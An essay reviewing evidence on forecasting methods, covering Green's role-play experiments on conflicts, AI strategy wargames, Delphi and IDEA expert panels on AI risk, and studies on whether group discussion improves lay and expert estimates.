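Game theorists study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, so they should be good at predicting disputes. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, tested them on eight real cases, including a strike by American football players, a fight for control of a telephone company and an argument between an employee and her manager over a pay grade. Green disguised the names, described each case up to the point of decision and listed three to six things the parties might have done. Participants picked the one they thought had happened. Green excluded the answers of anyone who recognised the case.

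One of the eight was a 1975 dispute over the River Euphrates. Syria had built a dam and was filling its reservoir, which reduced the flow of water into Iraq. Both countries were massing troops on their border, Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam, and Saudi Arabia had called the two sides together to seek a peaceful solution. The options were that Iraq would declare war, that Iraq would bomb the dam, or that Syria would release more water.

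Some students read the description and chose an option, and 51% of them got it right, as did six of eight game theorists. Other students played the people at the meeting and negotiated, and Green counted each group's decision as its forecast. In nine groups out of ten, Syria released more water, as it did in 1975.

The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight disputes.

| Dispute | Random choice | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Students acting it out |
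|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over public funding | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Company's investment in new plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
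| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |
| **Average Brier score** | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The last row is a calculation that treats the share of each group choosing the real decision as the group's probability for it.

Few people expected this. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and mediators how accurate each method would be. Their median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for students acting out the dispute and 30% for students judging alone.

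Adding students to a panel of game theorists would not have helped unless the students acted out the disputes. If the panel had given equal weight to the answers of game theorists and of students judging alone, its Brier score would have been 0.51, about the same as choosing at random. The two groups often made the same mistake. On the artists' protest, for example, 5% of the students and 6% of the game theorists chose the right answer, compared with 17% for a random choice. Green also found that the most common answer among the game theorists was right in three of the eight disputes, while the most common answer among students who acted them out was right in seven.

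One likely reason is that each side's move depends on the other side's last one, and several rounds of this are hard to follow in one's head. In the football case, only 13% of the students judging alone predicted that the players would strike for most of the season. Students who negotiated face to face, making or refusing concessions, reached that outcome 60% of the time.

### Experts who judge alone

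Game theorists may be the wrong experts to forecast a pay dispute. *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) compared people with relevant expertise in conflicts with novices. Without any special method, the experts correctly forecast the decision 32% of the time and the novices 29%.

More experienced game theorists weren't more accurate either. Those with less than five years in the field were right 38% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. Game theorists who spent less than 40 minutes on a forecast did slightly better than those who spent longer. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't suggest that a more senior panel or a longer deadline would have produced better forecasts.

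Experts were more accurate when they used a method called structured analogies, in which they list similar past disputes, rate how similar each one is and use the outcomes to make a forecast. Green (2003), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that experts using the method were right 45% of the time, against about a third for experts without it. That is halfway between the accuracy of judging alone and that of acting the dispute out. The method also relies on knowledge of many earlier disputes, which experts have and students mostly lack.

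These studies share some data, so they confirm one another less strongly than they seem to. More than half of the 354 forecasts by students judging alone in Green's 2005 paper came from his earlier work with Armstrong on expertise.

### How far does the result reach?

If acting out a dispute were no better than asking a game theorist, it would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight comparisons, so its advantage is unlikely to be luck. The advantage could still come from how Green ran the experiments or chose the disputes.

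Group size alone probably doesn't explain the gap in accuracy. In Green's 2003 figures, 492 participants produced 105 role-played forecasts, or nearly five people per forecast, but pooling game theorists' answers barely helped.

Hindsight is a more serious worry. For six of the disputes, Green wrote the list of options after the dispute had ended. Someone who knows the ending may give more space to the facts that led to it, and role-players might pick up on those hints. In the other two disputes, the students who acted them out were still more accurate than the game theorists, by 60% to 29% for the football players' dispute and 82% to 50% for the nurses', but two disputes are a small sample.

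The options also made the task easier than real forecasting, because someone had already narrowed the possible outcomes to a short list. Green asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10, and in three of the eight disputes even the best option had a median rating below 10. The methods ranked in the same order on this measure, with role-played forecasts averaging 6.6, game theorists' forecasts 4.3 and random choices 4.1.

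Green acknowledges that the game theorists apparently didn't build formal models, so the experiments tested what game theorists know rather than game theory itself. In 2005, Green found no comparisons of these methods except those he and Armstrong had made. The finding therefore rests mainly on the work of two researchers who recommend the method.

For an organiser deciding whom to invite, the biggest gap in this evidence is that all the role-players were students. Green compared students who acted with experts who didn't, so the experiments can't show whether experts would have acted the disputes out more accurately. They do show that a good written description can give role-players much of the knowledge they need, because the students playing Syrian officials presumably knew little about Syria beyond what they had read. But someone has to be able to write that description. An exercise on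 AI would need an accurate account of what the Chinese government wants from its AI companies, and *AI 2027* got that wrong.

The disputes were also short, and each had a few parties who knew one another and faced one main decision. The course of AI over a decade depends on a long series of decisions, each of which changes the next. If a role-play predicted each decision correctly 62% of the time and its errors were unrelated, its chance of getting five in a row right would be 0.62⁵, or about 9%. Green's results are a reason to act out a single negotiation between a government and an AI company, but a much weaker reason to believe the last turn of a game that covers ten years.

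### Why a detailed future seems likelier

In *Expert Political Judgment*, the study in which political experts did little better than chance, Tetlock asked specialists on Canada and on Japan to imagine detailed scenarios for each country's future. As they described more possibilities, they judged those possibilities more likely, until the probabilities they gave to outcomes that could not all happen added up to more than 100%.

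Foxes, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities more than hedgehogs did, probably because they were more open-minded. According to Collins, when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribes, and hedgehogs by 19%. People who take new possibilities seriously may also take too many of them seriously at once.

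The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If *s*(A) is the support for A and *s*(B) the support for the alternative, the judged probability of A is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Breaking a description into parts, which the theory calls unpacking, usually increases its support because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. In a made-up example, an organiser asks a panel whether AI will cause a serious accident next year. "A serious accident" has a support of 4 and "no serious accident" has 6, so the panel says 4/10, or 40%. The organiser then replaces the first description with "a power cut, a market crash, a hospital error or some other serious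 accident". If the four parts have supports of 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1, the total is 7, and the panel says 7/13, or 54%, although the risk of an accident has not changed.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether people simply take a detailed list as a hint that the researcher thinks the event is likely. They had people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The average estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%, even though the digit was obviously arbitrary and so couldn't be a hint.

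The effect depends on which examples are listed. When the examples are untypical, people sometimes judge an event less probable than when it is described without them. An outsider who suggests a far-fetched route to disaster might therefore make the disaster seem less likely, even though it is at least as probable as any one route to it.

Organisers can reduce the distortion by describing every alternative in equal detail, including the futures in which little happens. This helps more than only making the probabilities add up to 100%. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes how the Good Judgment Project trained some of its forecasters to develop scenarios by exploring assumptions, considering best and worst cases and making the probabilities of all options add up to 100%. That last rule prevents the contradiction Tetlock found, but not the shift in the accident example, where the panel's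 answers add up to 100% both before and after the unpacking. *Support Theory* also found that the effect is weaker when people judge frequencies, so an organiser could ask how many of 100 similar cases would end in an accident.

Role-play can avoid the problem because nobody has to state a probability. Green counted the groups' decisions, so if nine groups in ten release the water, the forecast is 90%. Asking players after a single game how likely its ending is will produce a different kind of answer, since they have just spent hours on one detailed sequence of events.

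### Who plays the AI games?

The AI exercises with the most published detail are Intelligence Rising, the "Day After AGI" games at RAND and the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise. All three mostly attract people who already work on AI or policy.

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues review 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among branches of AI. At least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and in 25 games they made up more than half of the players. All five conference games were at effective altruism events. Players elsewhere ranged from laypeople to specialists, but the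 groups came largely through word of mouth and tended to be young, well educated and affluent.

The players didn't forecast AI progress, because the designers had fixed its path in advance. The designers made progress faster than their own median estimates to show players that it might surprise them, and by 2024 the faster path had turned out to be closer to reality. The game's accuracy on technology therefore came from the designers and was partly accidental. The game was less accurate about companies, since its firms were giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while in reality start-ups produced many of the leading systems.

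Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. The three facilitators also designed the game, interpreted it and wrote the paper, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. These limits make it hard to interpret their impression that the game can greatly change players' beliefs about AI. Support theory is another reason for caution, because players who have just acted out a detailed path to transformative AI may find it more plausible whether or not they have better evidence for it.

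RAND's exercises usually put 10 to 16 people in the roles of senior US officials. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players must advise the president before they know who is responsible. In the second turn, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times in 2025 with 50 players. About a third were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. RAND chose players for their careers and knowledge, and wanted a varied group because the effects of advanced AI are uncertain.

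*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 officials, analysts and subject experts. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers another 26 games, on economic disruption, that included people from business and civil society. In nearly all 26, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than safety nets could respond.

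Girven, one of RAND's organisers, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The Robot Insurgency exercise also lacks the back-and-forth that probably made Green's students accurate. Its players are all on the American side, debating what to recommend, and nobody plays China, so nobody can refuse an offer or respond to a threat.

The AI Futures Project's game does set rivals against each other. According to its *About Us* page, the project has run the game more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players in sessions of about four hours. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The project starts there because it considers this the last point where its story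 is close to a robust prediction, so the players act out only the part that the designers trust least.

Most of these games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games reach a world war. Theft of AI secrets and fighting over Taiwan also recur in Intelligence Rising. The agreement between the two games is weak evidence that such things will happen, because their designers come from the same small research community and the games attract similar players. The AI Futures game also has a theft built into its opening. The evidence would be stronger if players from other backgrounds, such as Chinese officials or military historians, repeatedly reached the same endings.

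### Do experts play differently?

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has run crisis games with former foreign ministers, technology executives and military cyber officers. In The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider says that cyber and nuclear experts play crises "very similarly" and differ only in the details. A cyber specialist might, for example, call up the National Guard to strengthen defences at home, which others wouldn't think of. If this holds more widely, a game needs only a few specialists to supply realistic options, and the other seats can go to people from other backgrounds. But Schneider's players were all accomplished professionals, and the games compared their choices with one another's rather than with real events.

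In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) analysed a more controlled game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, and the researchers randomly varied parts of the scenario. The experts' choices depended on whether China seemed to want to escalate, but not on how accurate a new AI weapon was or how well its crew was trained.

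The comparison group was language models playing teams of people with backgrounds similar to the experts'. The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did and differed on the rest. Giving the simulated players extreme personalities, such as "pacifist" or "aggressive sociopath", made no significant difference. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, a simulation whose players all act alike is a poor way to find out whether real players' backgrounds matter, and the study had no human novices.

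Facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that players with technical backgrounds concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation or markets. Players, who were mostly from Europe and the US, were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. Even Americans had trouble switching between playing presidents of different parties. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether confident players are more accurate, so confidence in a role isn't enough reason to assign it to someone.

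RAND's four Robot Insurgency games came close to testing whether it matters who plays. In one, all 11 players were current or former officials, while in another, 11 of the 12 were analysts, nine of them junior. But Smith and colleagues pool the results. For example, they mention that players in two games discussed how the public would react, but not which two. The attack is also fictional, so there is no real decision to compare with the players' choices.

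A workshop described in Partnership on AI's *planning for more than one future* mixed its participants more deliberately. About a third came from industry, including leading AI laboratories, and most of the rest came from unions and civil society. They worked through two versions of 2030 together, so there was no separate group of insiders to compare with the mixed group.

None of these AI exercises both varied who took part and scored the results against what happened, so we don't know whether non-experts make an AI role-play more or less accurate. The closest evidence comes from Green's students. RAND could check its existing notes to see whether groups of officials and groups of analysts recommended different things. That would show whether the choice of players affects the recommendations, but not which players were right.

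## Does a mixed panel improve a Delphi study?

Delphi studies have usually been more accurate than a plain average of people's answers, but there is very little evidence on whether a mixed panel makes them more accurate still. The experiments that varied the panel's membership mostly measured opinions. Those that checked answers against the truth mainly compared specialists with one another, and found that reputation was a poor guide to accuracy. This supports recruiting specialists who are less well known, but it is much weaker evidence for including the public.

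### Round by round

In the first round of a Delphi study, panellists usually give a short written reason with each answer. Before each new round, the organiser sends everyone an anonymised summary, such as the median and spread of the answers, sometimes with the reasons attached. After two or three rounds, the organiser combines the final answers.

Suppose four AI researchers and a hospital administrator estimate what share of a country's hospitals will let AI read X-rays without a doctor checking the results by 2030. The researchers say 5%, 10%, 10% and 15%. The administrator says 60%, because several hospital groups have already signed contracts for such a system. The second round could go at least two ways.

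| | Answers (%) | Median | Mean | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 5, 10, 10, 15, 60 | 10 | 20 | 55 |
| Second round, if panellists see the reasons | 10, 20, 20, 25, 50 | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Second round, if panellists see only the numbers | 5, 10, 10, 12, 15 | 10 | 10.4 | 10 |

If the true figure is 30%, seeing the reasons halves the median's error. If panelists see only the numbers, the administrator moves toward the others' estimates. The panel then looks far more certain, but its median is no more accurate than before and its mean is a good deal less accurate.

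Anonymity should make panellists less likely to give in like this. If they don't know whose answer is whose, they can't defer to the professor or dismiss the administrator, and they can change their minds without losing face. The feedback replaces a discussion and includes answers that a nervous participant might have withheld in a meeting. But a written reason can reveal its writer's job, and panellists can still see from the median where the majority stands.

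### The accuracy record

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments on the method. Delphi did better than a simple average of judgments from people who never interacted in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They found no consistent evidence that it does better than other structured procedures.

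A count of wins doesn't show how big the gains were. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the method its inventors conceived, partly because the experiments didn't control how expert the panellists were or what feedback they received. An organiser of a mixed panel needs those details most. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, adds that there are few validation studies and that they often leave out the relevant conditions.

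The tally also doesn't explain why answers improve. Panellists may change their answers because someone gave a good reason, which adds information, or because they are outnumbered, which only adds agreement. There is some evidence that panellists with more expertise are less willing to move towards the average. If so, the non-experts on a mixed panel would move most, and the final answer would drift towards the experts' view. This helps when the experts are right, but when they share an error, it removes the different errors that could have offset it. Organisers should therefore keep the first-round answers and compare them with the final ones.

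### Studies that varied the panel

Hussler, Muller and Rondé compared the answers of experts and lay people about the future of nuclear energy in France. A comparison like this can show how far the two groups differ, but not which is more accurate until the outcomes are known.

Spickermann, Zimmermann and von der Gracht (2014), in *Surface- and deep-level diversity in panel selection*, studied which panellists gave extreme answers in a Delphi on the future of transport. Panellists' values had a significant influence, while expertise mattered mainly in combination with other characteristics. An organiser who varies only job titles may therefore miss an important source of disagreement. The study didn't measure whether the extreme answers were accurate. Belton, Wright and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of Delphi group size and opinion diversity on participant experience*, varied group size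 and diversity of opinion, but measured how mentally demanding and satisfying people found the process rather than how accurate their forecasts were.

None of these three studies scored panellists against what happened, so they can't settle whether a mixed panel forecasts better.

### Reputation and accuracy

Better evidence comes from questions with known answers. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops with 123 specialists in health, ecology and biosecurity, from relative novices to people with decades of experience. The participants first rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do. They then privately answered five to ten factual questions from their own field, discussed the anonymous results and answered again.

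Participants agreed closely about who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even though most participants in some workshops were strangers who had heard only a one-minute introduction from each other. If status forms that quickly, a lay participant in an open meeting will probably begin with the lowest status.

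Status was a poor predictor of accuracy, however. Burgman and colleagues measured error, so a negative correlation means that highly rated people did better. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, and none was statistically significant. With only 13 to 25 people in a workshop, only a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.55 or more would have been significant, so a modest real link could easily go undetected. Five of the six correlations after discussion were negative, but their average was only −0.21, which would explain less than 5% of the variation in accuracy between people.

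Discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops. In five of them, the group's average after discussion was about as good as the most highly regarded person's answers, or better. This comparison favors the group because it uses that person's answers from before the discussion. In the frog ecology workshop, several of the most experienced participants were among those who improved most.

*Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* found a similar pattern when people judged which published research findings would replicate. Education, publications and experience had no detectable relationship with accuracy, but numeracy and self-rated knowledge of statistics were moderately related to it. The more accurate participants were also more likely to say that a claim was outside their expertise.

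All of Burgman's participants had some relevant training, so the results are a good reason to invite a junior ecologist as well as a professor, but they don't show that someone with no training in ecology would do as well. In the pandemic survey described earlier, lay people did clearly worse than experts.

### The IDEA protocol

Burgman helped to develop a version of Delphi called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each panellist first investigates the question alone and makes a private estimate. The group then discusses the anonymous estimates with a facilitator, who asks people at the extremes to explain their reasoning. Each panellist then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which adopts the protocol, the experts don't have to agree or even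 change their first answer.

The protocol also splits each estimate into four questions to reduce overconfidence. Panellists give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. The organiser then rescales every range to the same confidence level, usually 80%. If someone gives a best guess of 20, a range of 10 to 40 and 60% confidence, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives a range of about 7 to 47.

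In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol with forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to forecast 14 quantities, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef. They could later score the forecasts for 13 of these quantities. Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those became more accurate.

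Some of the changes came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant first estimated 60 starfish per survey, then cut the estimate to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. Another had been wrong about which town the reef was near. Most people changed few answers, so there was little sign that participants were just following the majority. However, Hemming and colleagues had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again.

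The gains were also smaller for the groups than for their members. When individuals changed their best guess, the new one was closer to the truth about two thirds of the time. When a group's average changed, it was closer only 52% of the time. The groups were still much more reliable than individuals, and after the second round six of the eight were more accurate than three quarters of the participants.

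Hemming and colleagues had also asked participants to nominate experts, as well as "novices" who might still have some insight. Thirteen of the nominated experts and six of the novices took part. The novices may have been slightly less accurate and more overconfident, but six people are too few to tell. Some of the most accurate participants were people nobody had nominated. Years of experience and employer didn't predict accuracy either.

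Combining all 58 participants was no better than using a typical group of five to nine. Most were ecologists of some kind, so they may have made some of the same errors. This suggests that ten more AI researchers would add little to a panel that already has ten, but it doesn't show that ten nurses would add more.

The protocol has also worked outside ecology. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) used it to forecast geopolitical events and found that it performed well against both an equally weighted average and a prediction market.

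### Who sits on the AI risk panels?

The largest recent Delphi on AI risk had no lay panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and those who nominated themselves had to pass the same screening. Of those who named their employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at leading AI companies.

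The panel rated 24 risks, and each expert estimated the severity only of those they said they knew about. Assuming organisations take no extra precautions, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Catastrophes included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

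These forecasts can be partly checked. The panel gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and 18 of them at least a 10% chance, so the expected number that do is at least 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1. This holds even if the risks are linked, although one disaster could count under several risks. If no catastrophe occurs, the estimates will look too high, but that wouldn't prove them wrong, because linked risks could produce either no catastrophes or several at once.

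Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts aren't forecasters with a track record, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than most. Adding superforecasters would probably have lowered the estimates, since they gave catastrophe lower probabilities in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. We won't know before 2030 whether lower estimates would have been more accurate.

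One question did ask the whole panel, including people who had not claimed expertise in particular risks, to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24 on that question, but only 20th when the people who claimed expertise in it rated its severity. Non-specialists may have noticed something that the specialists' severity scale missed, or chosen a risk they encountered every day. The two questions also asked about different things, so we can't attribute the gap to expertise alone.

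The panel rated AI users and people affected by AI's decisions as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but it reserved no seats for either group. The survey also asked who should be responsible for each risk. That is largely a question of values, so even complete agreement wouldn't make the answer accurate.

The published results give only the panel's final ratings and don't compare rounds, so they don't show whether the feedback changed anyone's answers. In later rounds, the survey filled in people's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easier to leave them unchanged. The data are public, so another researcher could check how much the answers changed between rounds.

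*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a smaller, two-round Policy Delphi from mid-2024 with 29 European specialists in AI and digital policy. A Policy Delphi is meant to bring out disagreements rather than settle them. One of the study's topics was the role citizens should play in governing AI, but the panellists were all experts.

### Two groups, two agreements

A pilot study by the research organisation SaferAI gives the clearest view of how AI risk estimates move between rounds. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the IDEA protocol with a handful of cybersecurity experts. The experts saw hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty and, for each one, estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware if its AI could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.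 The baseline chance without AI was 25%.

The organisers split the experts into two groups with a similar mix of public and private employers and gave both the same material. The table shows their answers to the second-easiest puzzle.

| | First estimates (%) | Estimates after discussion (%) | Average after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 35, 40, 42, 55 | 35, 41, 45, 45 | 41.5 |
| Group B | 25.1, 27, 30 | 27, 28, 28 | 27.7 |

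Within each group, estimates moved closer together, but the two groups stayed far apart. Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to be good evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems. Group B's answers ended up within one percentage point of one another, and an organiser who had run only that group might have taken this as a sign of a reliable estimate. But similar people with the same evidence had reached a figure about 14 points higher, so at least one group had agreed on a wrong answer.

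Comparing two separate panels is therefore a simple check on the agreement within each. It would also be a good way to test a mixed panel, with one group of experts and another of experts and outsiders.

SaferAI involved outsiders in its work, but not as panellists. Professional forecasters supplied the pilot's 25% starting figure. In a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), superforecasters led the discussion and nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates. The team had approached 43 experts, and the workload may be one reason so few accepted. A single attack scenario could require 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason. A lay participant would struggle with that, and even the experts made mistakes. One gave an estimate three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering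 the baseline. The team also warns that all nine experts might be far from the truth.

Because experts are scarce, some researchers have replaced them with language models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a panel of 50 simulated experts, created by giving copies of one small OpenAI model 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. These roles are more varied than those on any of the human panels, but the members' errors are probably much more alike than their job titles suggest because they are all the same model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues simulated five cybersecurity experts, whose answers varied less than those of human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

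## Do citizens' assemblies make lay judgements more accurate?

Nobody has shown that citizens' assemblies make lay judgements more accurate, because assemblies usually decide what should happen and rarely make predictions. In experiments on questions with known answers, a short discussion can make ordinary people's estimates much more accurate, but the gain depends on how the group talks and whom its members listen to.

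### How an assembly works

Organisers of a citizens' assembly send letters to thousands of randomly chosen addresses, then pick members from the volunteers so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region. The members hear from experts, discuss the subject in small groups with facilitators and vote on recommendations.

Organisers choose whom to invite by lottery, but most people ignore the letter. For a Belgian panel on AI in 2024, 16,200 letters produced 1,170 volunteers for 60 seats. For a Swiss assembly in 2025, 7,000 letters produced 177 people (2.5%) willing to give up four days. Organisers can correct for graduates volunteering more often, but it is harder to correct for volunteers being unusually interested in AI.

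The political scientist James Fishkin developed a variant called the deliberative poll, which is easier to study. A random sample of people fills in a questionnaire, reads briefing material that people on different sides have checked, discusses the issue in moderated groups, questions experts and then fills in the same questionnaire again. The participants don't have to agree on anything.

Researchers usually measure participants' knowledge, opinions and political divisions at these events. Participants tend to answer more factual questions correctly afterwards, and many change their opinions. They may also move closer together politically. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend, and supporters of the two parties ended up closer on policy and less hostile to each other than those in a comparison group.

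Discussion can also have the opposite effect. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss subjects such as global warming with people from their own city. Both groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. An AI panel whose members nearly all come from one community resembles the Colorado groups more than a deliberative poll.

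None of these measurements shows whether people forecast more accurately. Someone can learn how a language model works and come to dislike the other party less, yet still forecast unemployment badly.

### One minute of talk

Experiments on questions with known answers come closer to testing whether discussion improves accuracy. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested 5,180 audience members at an event in Buenos Aires. Working alone, each person first had 20 seconds to answer each of eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had a minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

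The main analysis covers the 280 groups with complete answers, or 1,400 people. Averaging the answers that four groups (20 people) agreed on after talking for a minute gave an error 49% lower than averaging all 1,400 people's first answers, given before the discussion.

The improvement came from discussion, since on the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging the second answers reduced the error by less than 3% compared with the first. The groups were also more accurate than seven simple rules for combining their members' first answers, including taking the median and trusting the most confident person. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement.

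Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, much as SaferAI's two groups of cybersecurity experts settled on different figures. As a result, averaging second answers from different groups gave an error 26% lower than averaging the same number from the same groups. An organiser who wants accuracy should therefore keep several groups separate. The Belgian panel rotated its members between subgroups, which spreads ideas but makes the 60 people more like a single group.

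There are two reasons not to expect gains this large on forecasts about AI. First, the crowd's mean was a fairly weak benchmark. Navajas and colleagues discarded the wildest answers, but the remaining high guesses can still raise a mean a lot, and the crowd's median would probably have been harder to beat. Second, someone in a group of five may know roughly how tall the Eiffel Tower is, or have a good way of working it out, and the others can recognise this, whereas nobody can recognise the right probability of an AI disaster in the same way.

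### Numbers without reasons

Seeing other people's answers without hearing their reasons helps much less. In a Zurich experiment reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), 144 students worked in groups of 12, each alone at a computer. They estimated facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, giving five estimates per question and earning money for accurate ones. Between estimates, each group saw its average answer on two of the six questions, every member's answer on another two, and no answers from the group on the last two.

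When students saw others' answers, their own answers converged, but the group's error didn't fall significantly. The correct answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so a range around the middle answers had to include about one more person's answer on each side to contain it. Yet the students became more confident.

The identity from the section on averaging implies that if the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same, the members' average error must have shrunk by as much as the spread. Becker (2018) notes in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that a re-analysis of the Zurich data confirmed this. The typical student learned something from the others, but someone who used only the group's combined answer gained nothing.

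Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the combined answer, and ran a larger one with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola. Its 1,360 participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. Some worked alone. The others were in networks of 40 and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, then revised their own answer twice. In half of the networks, everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other half, one person had far more than the rest.

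In the networks of equals, the spread of answers fell by 43%, as in Zurich, but accuracy also improved. The average individual error fell by 23%, the error of the group's median by 12% and that of its mean by 10%. The people who started closest to the truth changed their answers least, so they pulled the others towards their own answers.

In the centralised networks, the group improved if the central person's first answer lay on the side of the truth, and got worse if it lay on the other side.

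A small example shows how this works. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people say 90, 150 and 180, so their mean is 140. Each then moves to a weighted average of their own answer and the average of the answers they can see:

new answer = *a* × own answer + (1 − *a*) × average of the answers seen,

where *a* is the weight people give to themselves.

| Who sees whom | Weight on own answer | New answers | New mean |
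|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | 0.5 for all | 127.5, 142.5, 150 | 140 |
| Everyone sees everyone | 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 | 97.5, 142.5, 132 | 124 |
| The others see only the person who said 90 | 0.5 for all | 127.5, 120, 135 | 127.5 |
| The others see only the person who said 180 | 0.5 for all | 135, 165, 150 | 150 |

When all three people are equally stubborn, their estimates move closer together but the mean doesn't change, as the Zurich study suggested. When the most accurate person is the most stubborn, the mean becomes more accurate. In the last two rows, the mean moves towards the estimate of whoever is in the middle.

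However, equal networks aren't always best. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When first answers were spread fairly evenly around their average, groups did better if everyone had a similar influence. When a few answers were enormous, groups did better if some people had more influence than others, because the plain mean gave those few answers too much weight. Most of the questions drew a few enormous answers.

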